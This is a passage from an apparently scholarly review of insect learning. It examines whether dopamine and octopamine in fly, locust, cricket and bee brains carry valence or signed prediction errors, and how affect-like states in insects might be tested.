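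The locust's rule has three factors, but it does not quite multiply them. If it did, the synapse could not change without the modulator, octopamine. The synapse does change without octopamine, and adding octopamine alters the effect of spike timing so that only weakening remains. The link to reward is partly inferred, because the experimenters injected the octopamine and did not test what the locusts had learned. The idea that octopamine signals reward comes largely from other insects.

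### What "postsynaptic" refers to

Two further fly studies report that "postsynaptic" activity matters. A Kenyon cell is postsynaptic where it receives signals from dopamine neurons and presynaptic where it sends signals to output neurons, so these findings don't necessarily restore the third factor.

Ueno, Suzuki and colleagues (2017, *Coincident postsynaptic activity gates presynaptic dopamine release to induce plasticity in Drosophila mushroom bodies*) removed fly brains and electrically stimulated two inputs to the mushroom body, the smell pathway and the nerve fibres that probably carry shock signals from the body. The postsynaptic cells in this study are the Kenyon cells. Stimulating both inputs together enhanced these cells' later calcium responses to the smell pathway for at least two hours.

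The researchers then used a protein that brightens when a neuron releases its transmitter, and found that the dopamine neurons released dopamine only when both inputs were active. Blocking the Kenyon cells' receptors for the smell signal stopped the release, but blocking the same type of receptor in the dopamine neurons did not. The shock signal seems to reach the Kenyon cells through another transmitter, glutamate, and the Kenyon cells then somehow allow the dopamine neurons to release dopamine. If this also happens in living flies, some dopamine signals indicate that a smell and a shock have coincided, not just that a shock has occurred.

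Ueno and colleagues also found that dopamine alone could enhance the Kenyon cells' responses, whereas Yamada and colleagues saw no effect of dopamine alone. These results do not directly contradict each other, because Ueno's group measured calcium in the Kenyon cells and Yamada's group measured current in an output neuron. The output neuron did not have to fire in either case.

The postsynaptic cell in Pribbenow, Chen and colleagues (2022), *Postsynaptic plasticity of cholinergic synapses*, is the output neuron. When the researchers blocked transmitter release from Kenyon cells during training, flies formed no memory of sugar but a nearly normal memory of shock. Blocking signals from the M4/6 output neurons during sugar training did not impair the memory. So forming a sugar memory requires something downstream to receive the Kenyon cells' signal, but does not require M4/6 to pass it on.

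M4/6 neurons detect acetylcholine with receptors built from several kinds of subunit. Flies with less of the subunit α5 in these neurons performed poorly straight after sugar training. Flies with less α2 were normal at first but had poor memories three hours later. Neither change impaired memories of shock. In brains removed from flies, the researchers also blocked nerve impulses with a toxin and applied acetylcholine directly to an M6 neuron while activating dopamine neurons. The neuron's response to acetylcholine changed even though no Kenyon cell was involved.

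That last response became larger, whereas sugar training in a living fly makes M4/6 respond less to the smell. Pribbenow and colleagues point out that flooding the neuron with acetylcholine is unlike the sparse input it normally receives. The experiment therefore shows that the output neuron can change, but gives little evidence about how it changes during ordinary learning.

Whether the sugar rule has a third factor depends on what counts as a factor. The output neuron's receptors contribute to the change, but the Kenyon cell's own transmitter activates them. A third factor is useful in an equation only if it can vary while the other two stay the same, as the output neuron's firing did in the locust. No experiment described here shows a third factor varying independently in the fly. A two-factor rule fits shock learning well, and it fits sugar learning with some of the machinery located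 in the output neuron.

### What an account of valence loses

An error theory of valence can do without the third factor. Suppose an output neuron adds up its inputs to produce a prediction, V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where each x is the activity of a Kenyon cell and each w is the strength of its synapse. To reduce the squared error as quickly as possible, each synapse should change as follows:

change in wᵢ = a × xᵢ × (r − V)

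This is the Rescorla-Wagner rule applied to synapses. Its two factors are the Kenyon cell's activity and the error, and the output neuron's activity matters only through V, which is part of the error. A dopamine neuron could therefore carry the whole error if it received feedback from the output neuron. Webb describes this as a two-factor rule with feedback added. An error theory identifies valence with the sign and strength of the teaching signal, and these do not depend on the number of factors in the rule.

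A two-factor rule cannot distinguish between output neurons that share a supply of dopamine. If a smell activates a Kenyon cell that connects to two such neurons, both synapses weaken, even if only one of the neurons influenced what the fly did. This limitation is probably minor, because each compartment has only slightly more than two output neurons on average, so sending dopamine to the right compartment already excludes most of the wrong ones.

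The larger limitation is that the fly's rule does not reinforce particular actions. On Williams's list of features, a pleasant state motivates an animal to continue or repeat what it is doing. For a learning rule to favour a particular movement, the change in a synapse has to depend on whether the neurons behind that movement were active. In the fly's rule, the effect of dopamine depends on the smell instead. Even when a fly's own backward walking triggered the punishment signal in Amin's experiments, the fly learned to avoid the odour present at the time. The mushroom body thus gives value to cues, and evidence that pleasure reinforces actions would have to come from elsewhere in the fly's brain or from another animal.

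### The same kind of rule in the fly's compass

The fly also has a circuit that works like a compass in the ellipsoid body, a ring-shaped structure in the middle of the brain. Each part of the ring corresponds to a direction, and a patch of activity in the compass neurons moves around the ring as the fly turns. The circuit can estimate turns from the fly's own movements, but it makes small errors. Landmarks correct these errors, but in darkness they accumulate and the patch drifts away from the true direction.

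The fly is not born knowing where each landmark belongs on the compass and has to learn it. Ring neurons, which respond to visual features in particular positions, inhibit all the compass neurons. When a ring neuron and a compass neuron are active together, the inhibition between them weakens. The next time the landmark appears in the same position, the ring neurons it activates inhibit those compass neurons less than the others, and the patch of activity moves back to its earlier place.

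Plitt, Turner-Evans and colleagues found that this change depends on octopamine from EL neurons (*Octopamine instructs head direction plasticity*, 2025). These cells receive signals from compass neurons in one part of the ring and release octopamine onto nearby fibres of the ring neurons. As a fly walked on a ball in front of a virtual landmark, the octopamine signal moved around the ring with the fly's direction.

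The researchers tested whether the compass needs this octopamine by reducing an enzyme that EL neurons use to make it. In normal flies, the patch of activity drifted in darkness but followed the landmark when it was visible. In the altered flies, the patch drifted in both conditions, although it still moved when the fly turned. But these flies had lacked octopamine for a long time, so their synapses might have developed abnormally.

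The next experiment avoided this problem by silencing EL neurons only during learning. The researchers used a laser to activate compass neurons at eight places around the ring in turn, moving the landmark to match. After training, a normal fly's compass kept the new relation to the landmark. In other flies, the same laser pulses also silenced the EL neurons at each place. These flies' compasses had followed the landmark normally before training but did not learn the new relation.

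Flies with silenced EL neurons had an average error of about 90 degrees, which fits a complete failure to learn. Each fly went through two rounds of training, with target relations 180 degrees apart. If neither round changes the compass, its distances from the two targets add up to 180 degrees whatever its original setting, so the average error is 90 degrees.

Octopamine neurons can also drive the learning by themselves. When the researchers activated EL neurons instead of compass neurons and moved the landmark to match, the compass learned the new relation. Activating the EL neurons without a landmark had no such effect. But EL neurons also excite compass neurons, which might have been the real cause of the learning. The researchers therefore silenced the compass neurons at the same place while they activated the EL neurons, and the compass still learned. Plitt and colleagues conclude that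 the rule has two factors:

change in inhibition = −learning rate × ring neuron activity × octopamine

This rule has the same form as the mushroom body rule. In both circuits, a modulator acts on the fibres of the sending neuron, and the synapses weaken if that neuron is active at the time. The paper calls the similarity to part of the mushroom body "particularly striking". But the learning involved no reward or punishment. The octopamine carries a near copy of the compass signal, so its location on the ring indicates which way the fly is facing.

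Octopamine, which helps one part of the fly's brain learn about direction, can also contribute to learning about harm in another part. *An octopamine-specific GRAB sensor reveals a monoamine relay circuitry* reports that flies learned less well to avoid a smell paired with shock if they could not make octopamine or if their octopamine neurons were silenced.

### Dopamine, movement and familiarity

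Dopamine does not always carry valence either. In the fly's compass, Plitt and colleagues found that dopamine rose around the whole ring at once and peaked when the fly turned quickly. They suggest that it adjusts how much the compass learns at those moments. A high level indicates that the fly is turning fast, whether towards food or away from a threat.

Many dopamine neurons in the mushroom body also become more active when a fly walks. *Dopamine modulation of sensory processing and adaptive behavior in flies* reviews recordings of this in several compartments, including some involved in reward learning. The review suggests that movement makes these neurons more excitable, so that a weak cue can activate them. If walking alone released enough dopamine to change the synapses, a fly might learn to like any odor it smelled while walking. The recordings do not show whether this happens, so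 a rise in dopamine during walking is not yet evidence of a reward signal.

A single neuron can even affect both movement and learning. In *Individual dopaminergic neurons induce unique, yet overlapping combinations of behavioural modulations*, researchers activated single dopamine neurons in fly larvae. Several of the neurons both created a memory and immediately made the larvae bend more and crawl more slowly. Seeing such a neuron fire is therefore not enough to tell whether it is creating a memory, slowing the larva or doing both.

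In familiarity learning, dopamine changes the synapses without a separate reward or punishment. A fly reacts less to an odour once it is familiar. This learning takes place in the α′3 compartment, where the odour activates both the Kenyon cells and the dopamine neurons. Pribbenow and colleagues presented an odour ten times for one second, with six-second pauses. The response of the α′3 output neurons fell, while the Kenyon cells' calcium response did not. Familiarity learning therefore uses the same kinds of cells as learning that an odour predicts a shock, but the odour activates the dopamine neurons instead of the shock.

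A fly's reaction to a new smell could be simple alertness, with no tendency to approach or avoid, but novelty may also have valence of its own, since a new smell may be slightly alarming or interesting. The compass is a clearer case of learning without valence, because facing north is neither better nor worse for a fly than facing south, and the fly learns the landmark equally well in either position.

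### Would a link to approach and avoidance be enough?

A modulator can thus control learning without signalling anything good or bad, so the form of a learning rule cannot supply valence by itself. A defender of the sufficiency claim could accept this but reply that the claim covers only signed error signals, and the compass's octopamine has no positive or negative sign. On this view, a teaching signal carries valence only if it has a sign and that sign determines whether the animal approaches or avoids something.

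This rightly excludes the compass. Although a fly uses its compass to travel towards and away from places, octopamine at one part of the ring has no consistent effect on approach or avoidance. It changes which way the fly takes itself to be facing, and the effect on its path depends on where it is trying to go. Dopamine in the mushroom body acts on approach and avoidance more directly.

The sign of the valence depends on which events excite each set of dopamine neurons and on whether the output neurons in that compartment promote approach or avoidance. Aso and colleagues tested the effects of the output neurons. Firing rates cannot be negative, and dopamine usually weakens synapses both in compartments that learn about punishment and in those that learn about reward. If the approach-promoting and avoidance-promoting output neurons exchanged their connections to the rest of the brain, a shock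 paired with a smell would release the same dopamine and weaken the same synapses under the same learning rule, but the fly would learn to approach the smell.

Relief learning is a problem for the reply, because the same punishment neuron can make a smell repulsive or attractive, depending on timing. A defender can answer that both effects make sense if the neuron signals harm, because one smell predicts the harm and the other predicts its end. This seems reasonable, but it relies on what the signal stands for as well as its effect on behaviour. Similarly, dopamine rises when a fly walks, and a defender who denies that every walk is a small reward has to say that this part of the signal does not stand for a good outcome.

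So the reply succeeds, but only by adding two conditions that have nothing to do with how the synapses change. The modulator must respond to things that are good or bad for the animal, and the synapses it changes must control approach and avoidance. Unlike the compass, the fly's shock and sugar circuits meet both conditions, which makes them plausible candidates for functional valence. The strict form of the sufficiency claim also requires the modulator to carry a signed error. A dopamine neuron that fires whenever the fly receives a shock would meet the first two conditions but not this one.

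## Do insect dopamine and octopamine neurons signal errors or only rewards and punishments?

Experiments on behaviour suggest that crickets, and probably flies, do learn from signed errors. Recordings from the neurons themselves give a more mixed answer.

### What each account predicts

Suppose a smell has come to predict 0.9 units of sugar. The table compares a teaching signal that carries only the outcome with one that carries the error.

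| Sugar received | Outcome signal | Error signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 1 | 0.1 |
| None | 0 | −0.9 |
| 2 units | 2 | 1.1 |

Omitting an expected sugar reward separates the two accounts most clearly, because only an error signal then becomes negative. A larger reward than expected raises both signals, so an experimenter has to compare the sizes of the increases, for instance by also giving the same two units of sugar without a warning smell. Firing rates cannot be negative, so signaling a negative error requires either a baseline rate high enough to drop or a second neuron that fires when the outcome is worse than expected.

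Blocking is a behavioural test of the two accounts, because only the error account predicts it. Suppose an insect is shown a visual pattern with water on four trials, then the pattern and an odour together, again with water, on four more. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule with a learning rate of 0.4, the pattern's associative strength reaches 0.87 of its maximum after the first four trials. After the next four, the odour's strength is only about 0.06, compared with about 0.5 in an insect without the earlier training.

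### Blocking in crickets

Terao, Matsumoto and Mizunami (2015), in *Critical evidence for the prediction error theory in associative learning*, ran this experiment on male crickets that had gone four days without water. They fitted a syringe with a peppermint-soaked paper, a white-centred pattern or both, held it near the cricket for three seconds, and then touched a drop of water to the cricket's mouth. Before training and 30 minutes afterwards, they let each cricket explore a peppermint source and a vanilla source, and measured the share of time it spent at the peppermint.

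The table gives the results for the odour. In the first phase, each control group received the same stimuli as its partner group, but received the water at a different time. A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a change or difference this large.

| Group | First phase | Second phase | Rise in preference for odour | Difference from control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Pattern with water, 4 trials | Pattern and odour with water, 4 trials | Not significant (p = 0.077) | p = 0.0011 |
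| Control | Pattern and water apart | Same | p = 0.00018 | |
| One-trial blocking | Pattern with water, 4 trials | Pattern and odour with water, 1 trial | Not significant (p = 0.76) | p = 0.0096 |
| Control | Pattern and water apart | Same | p = 0.0033 | |
| Auto-blocking | Odour with water, 4 trials, on a drug | Odour with water, 1 trial | Not significant (p = 0.27) | p = 0.0017 |
| Control | Odour and water apart, on the drug | Same | p = 0.00061 | |

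Blocking also occurred in the other direction. Crickets given a single trial with odour and water, then four joint trials, showed no measurable learning of the pattern (p = 0.46), while control crickets learned it (p = 0.00066).

Theories of attention instead propose that blocking occurs because the animal stops attending to the odour, which adds no information. In the most influential versions, the animal can discover this only during the first joint trial, so it should learn about the odour normally on that trial. The error account predicts blocking even on that trial, because the pattern already predicts the water. Terao and colleagues found blocking after a single joint trial, which supports the error account.

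Trained crickets evidently noticed the odour even when it accompanied a familiar pattern. To test this, the researchers watched the palps, small feelers near the mouth that crickets extend and shake when they smell food. Trained crickets rarely did this for the pattern alone but often did it for the pattern and odour together, with no significant difference from controls.

The auto-blocking experiment needed only one cue. Terao and colleagues had proposed a circuit in which water excites an octopamine neuron and the Kenyon cells inhibit it. Pairing an odour with water strengthens the inhibition, so the neuron responds less to water that the odour predicts. Separately, the neuron's octopamine strengthens the connections that make the cricket approach the odour. A drug that blocks octopamine receptors should therefore prevent the cricket from learning to approach the odour, but not from learning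 that the odour predicts water.

The researchers gave crickets such a drug, epinastine, and paired the odour with water four times. The next day, after the drug had worn off, they gave one more pairing. The control crickets learned from this pairing, but the crickets that had received the earlier pairings did not. Neither the drug nor familiarity with the odour explains the failure, because the controls had experienced both. If octopamine had signalled only the reward, the pairings given under the drug should have had no lasting effect, and the crickets should have learned normally on the second day.

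Terao and Mizunami (2017), in *Roles of dopamine neurons in mediating the prediction error in aversive learning*, repeated the work with a 20% salt solution as the punishment. After eight pairings of a pattern with salt, crickets did not learn about an odour presented together with the pattern and salt in two trials, while controls learned to avoid it. For auto-blocking, the researchers paired an odour with salt six times under flupentixol, which blocks dopamine receptors. Two more pairings the next day had no measurable effect on these crickets, although controls learned from them. Crickets given epinastine instead learned on the second day. This fits crickets' use of octopamine for reward and dopamine for punishment. The one-trial blocking test was impossible because crickets learn nothing from a single pairing with salt, so theories of attention could still explain the ordinary blocking.

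Another theory holds that memories from the two phases compete during recall. Mizunami, Terao and Alvarez (2018), in *Application of a Prediction Error Theory to Pavlovian Conditioning in an Insect*, reject this explanation of auto-blocking, arguing that training under the drug leaves no memory. But their own explanation requires the same training to leave a hidden prediction, so their argument isn't conclusive.

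Another result fits the Rescorla-Wagner rule poorly. Under the rule, two new cues that appear together share the error, so the cricket should learn less about each than if it had been trained with that cue alone. In the numerical example, the odour would reach about 0.5 instead of 0.87. Terao and colleagues found no significant difference between crickets trained with both cues and crickets trained with the odour alone (p = 0.79) or the pattern alone (p = 0.73). With salt, adding an odour improved learning about the pattern. The preference test may be too coarse to detect the expected loss, or crickets may combine predictions in some other way.

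These experiments give good evidence that a cricket's learning depends on what it already expects. They give weaker evidence about what individual neurons signal, because nobody recorded the octopamine or dopamine cells during the training. Even in the proposed circuit, the error controls only the synapses that produce the response, while the inhibitory synapses that store the prediction change whenever the odour and the water coincide.

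### Why bees and flies may fail to show blocking

Early studies of honeybees reported something like blocking, but later studies with better controls did not find it reliably. Mizunami and colleagues describe one in which some pairs of odours produced blocking, some produced none, and with others the earlier training improved learning about the second odour. Attempts to show blocking in fruit flies failed. Some researchers have also had difficulty replicating it in rats.

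Bennett, Philippides and Nowotny (2021), in *Learning with reinforcement prediction errors*, argue that an insect can learn from errors and still fail to show blocking. The Rescorla-Wagner prediction of blocking assumes that the brain's response to a mixture of X and Y is the sum of its responses to X and to Y. Kenyon cell responses don't add up this way, partly because the cells receive shared inhibition.

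Suppose 100 Kenyon cells respond to odour X and, after training, their synapses contribute equally to a predicted reward of 1. If only 40 of these cells respond when odour Y is added to X, the prediction falls to 0.4. The reward then produces an error of 0.6, and the insect learns about Y. In Bennett and colleagues' simulations, blocking weakened as the mixture changed more of the response to X, and disappeared when it changed the whole response.

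This problem should be greatest when the two cues are similar, as when both are odours. Terao and colleagues used an odour and a visual pattern, which may explain why they succeeded. A mixture can also produce false blocking if it changes the response to Y so much that the animal later fails to recognise Y alone. This does not explain the cricket results, because control crickets learned about the odour from the same joint trials and recognised it afterwards.

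The absence of blocking is therefore weak evidence against error learning in bees and flies. But if error learning is compatible with both the presence and the absence of blocking, support for it has to come from other experiments.

### How the mushroom body could subtract a prediction

Bennett and colleagues also worked out how a fly's mushroom body could compute an error. They simplified it to an approach output A, an avoidance output B, a reward dopamine neuron R and a punishment dopamine neuron P. The difference A − B is the fly's prediction for a smell. Each dopamine neuron receives one kind of outcome, feedback from one output, and a constant input k from the Kenyon cells:

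R = reward + B + k

P = punishment + A + k

Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

R − P = (reward − punishment) − (A − B)

The right-hand side is the outcome received minus the outcome predicted. Suppose k = 2, both outputs start at 5, and the experimenter pairs a smell with sugar worth 3.

| Situation | A | B | R | P | R − P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smell alone, before training | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
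| First pairing with sugar | 5 | 5 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Sugar after long training | 5 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Sugar omitted after training | 5 | 2 | 4 | 7 | −3 |

The sugar at first raises R to 10. The extra dopamine weakens the synapses onto the avoidance output, so B falls. As B falls, it excites the reward neuron less, until R stays at its usual 7 when the same sugar arrives. If the sugar then doesn't arrive, R drops to 4.

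To keep the synapses from weakening to zero, the model strengthens active synapses whenever their dopamine neuron fires below a set rate, which is 7 in this example. Because B cannot fall below zero, the largest reward the fly can fully predict is 5. Sugar worth 6 would keep R at 8 however long the training lasted. A dopamine neuron that keeps responding to a strong, familiar reward could therefore belong to a circuit that computes errors for weaker rewards.

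A second version of the model removes the ceiling by giving each dopamine neuron information about both kinds of outcome and both outputs. The reward neuron fires at k plus the error, and the punishment neuron at k minus the error, as long as neither rate reaches zero. If an expected shock does not arrive, the reward neuron fires more. This version needs inhibitory connections that Bennett and colleagues postulated for adult flies, although larvae have similar ones.

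Huang and colleagues found that some dopamine neurons in the PPL1 cluster respond in opposite ways to reward and punishment. *Suppression of Dopamine Neurons Mediates Reward* reports that sugar also inhibits PAM-γ3 neurons, that this inhibition acts as a reward, and that activating the neurons teaches flies to avoid a smell. These findings support the idea that the same neurons can signal both good and bad outcomes. They don't show that the neurons signal errors, because an outcome can excite or inhibit a neuron even if nothing subtracts what the fly expected.

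Bennett and colleagues compared both versions with 439 published fly experiments, 235 of them controls, in which researchers had silenced or activated neurons. The simulated and actual effects correlated at 0.68 for the first version and 0.65 for the second. They left a comparison with models that keep learning stable by forgetting or by adaptation in the dopamine neurons for later work, so an error signal may fit the data without being needed to explain them.

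In *Prediction error drives associative learning and conditioned behavior* (2024), Jürgensen, Sakagiannis and colleagues modelled the fly larva with spiking neurons. In this model, each output neuron excites the dopamine neuron of its own compartment and inhibits the opposite one. Synapses that dopamine has weakened recover when the output neuron fires. The feedback makes the dopamine neurons encode an error, and the model accounts for how learning develops over time. The larva's wiring at least allows dopamine neurons to compare expected and actual reinforcement. In a study by Eschbach and colleagues that Webb reviews, output neurons supplied more than half of the input to some dopamine neurons, directly or through other cells.

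### Flies that learn from average rewards

A fly that keeps track of expected reward should be able to adjust its choices when rewards are uncertain. *Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila* (Rajagopalan, Darshan and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a Y-shaped arena. A single fly started in an arm with clean air and could enter either of two arms with different odours. If it reached the end of an odour arm, a flash of light could activate its sugar-sensing neurons, which rewarded the fly without filling it up. Rewards became available with a set probability and stayed available until the fly collected them. The probabilities changed after every 80 choices.

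The 18 flies roughly followed Richard Herrnstein's matching law, under which animals divide their choices in proportion to the rewards they receive from each option. Their preferences were slightly weaker than the law predicts. A model that averaged rewards over roughly the last seven trials predicted their choices best, and the flies did not simply repeat a rewarded choice and abandon an unrewarded one.

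The researchers then compared learning rules for the synapses. If every reward weakens the active synapses by the same amount, the synapses for both odours eventually become weak and the simulated fly chooses about equally. If the rule instead uses the reward minus its recent average, synapses can strengthen as well as weaken, and the simulated fly shows matching. The second rule predicted the real flies' choices better on average (p = 0.0018). The reward-only rule fitted some flies better, and these flies tended to match poorly.

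The next experiment bypassed any subtraction that might happen before the dopamine neurons. The researchers directly activated reward dopamine neurons of the PAM cluster instead of sugar-sensing neurons, so every reward produced a similar dopamine signal whatever the fly expected. Simulated flies trained this way chose the better odour about 75% of the time when only that odour was rewarded, but showed no preference when the two odours had reward probabilities of 80% and 20%.

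The real flies behaved very similarly. They preferred an odour that was the only source of reward, but showed no significant preference between the 80% and 20% odours. Flies rewarded through their sugar-sensing neurons did prefer the 80% odour. When the reward probabilities kept changing, the reward-only rule better predicted the choices of flies given direct dopamine rewards (p = 0.016). These results suggest that dopamine neurons normally receive or compute a reward signal with an expectation already subtracted.

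A weaker reward could also have reduced the preferences, since light may not activate dopamine neurons deep in the brain as effectively. This is less likely because the preferences closely matched the predicted levels. The expectation in the fitted rule is an average of recent rewards, whereas the Rescorla-Wagner rule subtracts a prediction based on the cues that are present. Dopamine neurons that became less responsive after frequent rewards might produce a similar result without any feedback from the output neurons.

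### When an expected shock does not arrive

If a fly learns from signed errors, the omission of an expected shock should act somewhat like a reward, because the outcome is better than expected. Researchers study this through extinction, in which a learned response declines because the outcome no longer follows the cue. The review *Neural Circuits Underlying Behavioral Flexibility* explains that extinction is widely thought to leave the original memory in place.

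*Integration of Parallel Opposing Memories Underlies Memory Extinction* reports that flies can extinguish a shock memory only if their PAM dopamine neurons are working while they smell the odour again without a shock. Afterwards, the avoidance-promoting M4/6 output neurons respond less to the odour, as they do after sugar training. The fly thus seems to store a reward-like memory beside the shock memory. *A Mechanistic Model for Reward Prediction and Extinction Learning* reproduces extinction through the same mechanism, leaving the original memory intact.

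McCurdy, Sareen and colleagues (2021), in *Dopaminergic mechanism underlying reward-encoding of punishment omission during reversal learning in Drosophila*, looked for the neurons responsible in a related task. They paired one odour with shock for five trials and presented a second odour without shock, then switched the shock to the second odour for two trials. Among 17 types of dopamine neuron, only PAM-β′2a changed its response to the first odour during the reversal. The response had fallen while the odour predicted shock, and it rose after a single trial without shock.

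Activating PAM-β′2a during the trials without shock made flies avoid the first odour less, and silencing it made them avoid the odour more, so its activity contributes to the new learning. But a neuron that signals a pleasant surprise should respond more strongly than it did before training, and the response of PAM-β′2a rose no higher than that level. An error signal should also be largest the first time the shock fails to arrive. PAM-β′2a may instead reflect how promising the odour has become, although McCurdy and colleagues interpret the rise as a relative reward.

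Their explanation of the rise begins with another dopamine neuron, PPL1-γ2α′1, which responds to shock. Its dopamine weakens the synapses onto an output neuron that promotes approach. When the shocks stop, these synapses recover and the output neuron responds more to the odour. This output neuron excites PAM-β′2a, whose dopamine then weakens the synapses onto an output neuron that promotes avoidance. The absence of shock can thus produce a reward signal even if PPL1-γ2α′1 signals only whether a shock occurred.

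McCurdy and colleagues found no such change in PAM-γ5 neurons, though earlier work had linked some of these neurons to extinction. Flies may therefore use different circuits to process omitted shocks in extinction and reversal.

### Recordings from the neurons

The evidence that VUMmx1, an octopamine neuron in the bee, signals errors is weak. Menzel's review reports that the neuron responds less to sugar once an odour predicts it, as an error signal would. Webb traced this claim and found that the original papers offered it as a hypothesis. The only data Webb found were one example recording in a later review, not clearly linked to a published experiment. The neuron's increased response to the learned odour is better established, but a neuron could learn to respond to an odour without subtracting the predicted sugar from the sugar received.

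Recordings from fly dopamine neurons are also ambiguous. Bennett and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Dylla and colleagues repeatedly paired an odour with a shock. The neurons' responses to the shock declined, as expected if they signal errors. But the responses declined about as much when 90 seconds separated the odour from the shock, so Dylla's group concluded that the neurons were not signalling errors. Bennett and colleagues consider the evidence insufficient either way, and point out that responses to the odour grew with training, as the temporal-difference rule predicts.

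*Multi-timescale learning signals in Drosophila dopaminergic neurons* (Choi, Srinivasan and Grover, 2026) reports clearer results from trial-by-trial recordings of calcium activity as flies learned that a cue predicted a punishment. In PPM3 dopamine neurons, the response moved from the punishment to the cue. Activity fell when an expected punishment did not arrive and rose when the punishment was stronger than expected. These are the main features of a prediction error, but the sign is opposite to that of the classic mammalian dopamine neurons, since PPM3 activity rises when things are worse than expected.

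The same neurons also showed slower changes over many trials, as the flies learned the behaviour. When the researchers left a gap between cue and punishment, both the error-like responses and the slower changes appeared later in training. The neurons also developed an anticipatory response that tracked the expected time of the punishment. One type of neuron therefore seems to signal errors, the expected time of punishment and how far learning has progressed.

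However, PPM3 neurons send their fibres mainly to the central complex, a region in the middle of the brain that tracks the fly's heading. They don't belong to PPL1 or PAM, the two clusters that supply the mushroom body's learning compartments. The recordings therefore don't confirm the models of Bennett or Jürgensen, which concern dopamine in the mushroom body, but they do suggest that a fly can compute an error somewhere, perhaps with predictions that originate in the mushroom body.

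Movement could account for part of the PPM3 signal. Plitt and colleagues found that dopamine in the compass peaks when a fly turns quickly, and a strong punishment probably makes a fly move more. A fall in PPM3 activity when a punishment is omitted is harder to explain by movement, unless the flies also become unusually still.

### Errors in the brain and errors on paper

Webb argues that modellers too readily assume that the mushroom body's purpose is to reduce prediction errors. The assumption links fly learning to a successful theory, but the circuit's feedback connections could do other things. A model by Gkanias and colleagues connects six dopamine neurons and six output neurons, based on published evidence about small parts of the circuit. Its positive feedback loops stabilise memories and move information between compartments, and it has no direct loop that would subtract a prediction.

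Webb also discusses a 2021 model by Jiang and Litwin-Kumar, which had 200 Kenyon cells, 20 output neurons, 20 dopamine neurons and 60 feedback neurons. An optimisation procedure adjusted the network until it could perform several learning tasks. The network needed feedback for extinction and for second-order conditioning, in which an animal learns about a new cue from another cue that already predicts an outcome, but not for simple conditioning. The dopamine neurons developed many different responses. Their combined activity could be read as a prediction error, but the diversity of responses seemed important for performing the tasks. When the procedure trained the network to detect novelty instead, the dopamine activity looked different.

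Webb's argument weakens any inference from feedback wiring to error signals. It is a weaker objection to the evidence from auto-blocking in crickets, which rests on what the animals failed to learn. Anyone proposing a model without an error signal would have to explain how pairings that produced no visible learning could prevent learning the next day.

It is also easy to calculate an error for a learner that never computes one. The Rescorla-Wagner update for a single cue can take either of two equivalent forms:

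V + a(r − V) = (1 − a)V + ar

The left side describes learning from an error, and the right side describes a synapse that loses a fixed fraction of its strength on each trial and gains an amount proportional to the reward. The second synapse's teaching signal is the reward alone, yet its learning slows with training and its memory fades when the reward stops. Learning curves and simple extinction therefore cannot distinguish the two, but blocking can, because a synapse that only decays in this way is unaffected by what another cue predicts.

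The comparison could also happen outside the dopamine neuron. In *Predictive olfactory learning in Drosophila*, Zhao, Widmer and colleagues (2021) propose that dopamine carries either the error or only the strength of the shock. In the second version, the shock strength serves as a target, and synapses change until the output neuron's activity matches it. According to Webb, the dopamine response should shrink with training in the first version and grow in the second, and the existing evidence conflicts. The second version also requires the output neuron's activity to influence its own synapses, which fits poorly with Yamada's finding that these synapses weaken even when the neuron cannot fire.

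Comparing expected with available reward can affect an insect's actions without necessarily causing learning. Takemura and colleagues cite work on larvae that had learned to associate an odour with sugar. The larvae acted on the memory only when they expected more sugar than was already present. They evidently make this comparison, but the result could control their search for food without changing any synapses.

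In Bennett's first circuit, each dopamine neuron carries only part of the error. Suppose a trained fly expects sugar worth 3 and receives a shock worth 3 instead. The reward neuron falls from 7 to 4 and the punishment neuron rises from 7 to 10. An observer could calculate the overall error, −6, by subtracting the punishment neuron's rate from the reward neuron's, but no synapse in the circuit receives both signals. The fly corrects its predictions of reward and punishment separately. In the second circuit, each dopamine neuron would carry the overall error, so an experimenter could record it from a single neuron.

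If an overall error exists only in an observer's calculation, it has no effect on the fly, so it cannot be the fly's pleasure or displeasure, even in the functional sense. The separate errors for reward and punishment still could be, since each changes synapses that control approach or avoidance. Anyone who identifies valence with these errors would have to accept that a fly can be in a positive and a negative state at the same time.

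## Do bees and flies have affect-like states?

A mood lasts longer than a prediction error, which is momentary and concerns a single outcome. A mood also changes how an animal responds to things unrelated to what caused the mood. Bees and flies behave differently for some time after a stressful event, and bumblebees also do so after an unexpected drop of sugar. The best evidence comes from stressed bumblebees, which choose as if they expect less reward. It is less clear whether sugar raises bees' expectations or just makes them keener to feed.

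### Criteria for an affect-like state

Insects cannot report how they feel, so researchers look for properties that they can measure. Baciadonna, Macri and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates*, list seven, and insect studies rely mainly on four of them:

- The state persists after its cause has gone.
- It scales with its cause, so a stronger or repeated event has a larger effect.
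- It generalises, changing behaviour in situations other than the one that produced it.
- It has a positive or negative direction.

The other three are that the state changes behaviour quickly and involuntarily, engages the whole animal, and can inform or influence other animals. *Do Insects Have Emotions?* (Baracchi, Lihoreau and Giurfa, 2017) also mentions that different events should be able to produce the same behaviour.

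Ordinary learning meets some of these criteria. A fly that has learned to avoid a smell can keep avoiding it for hours, and stronger activation of its dopamine neurons during training produces a stronger memory. But the memory applies only to that smell and similar ones. Generalisation across situations is therefore the most useful criterion for separating an affect-like state from a memory or a reflex.

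### Flies after shadows, heat and vibration

Gibson and colleagues repeatedly passed a shadow over fruit flies, in an experiment that Baciadonna and colleagues review. The flies moved faster, hopped and sometimes froze. These responses grew stronger with more shadows and continued after the shadows stopped. The shadows also drove flies away from food, and flies that had seen more shadows took longer to return.

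Gibson's group called this a persistent state of defensive arousal and modelled it as a leaky integrator, a quantity that rises with each shadow and decays between shadows. Suppose each shadow adds 1 unit, the state loses 20% every second, and the fly returns to the food once the state falls below 0.5. After one shadow, the fly returns in about 3 seconds. Ten shadows, one second apart, raise the state to about 4.5, and the fly then takes almost 10 seconds to return.

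A single stored number can produce both persistence and scaling, so these two criteria are easy to meet. The evidence for generalisation is weaker. When a fly leaves food in response to the shadows, this shows that they matter more to it than feeding does, but the fly is still responding to the same threat. A stricter test would check whether the shadows change a later decision unrelated to predators.

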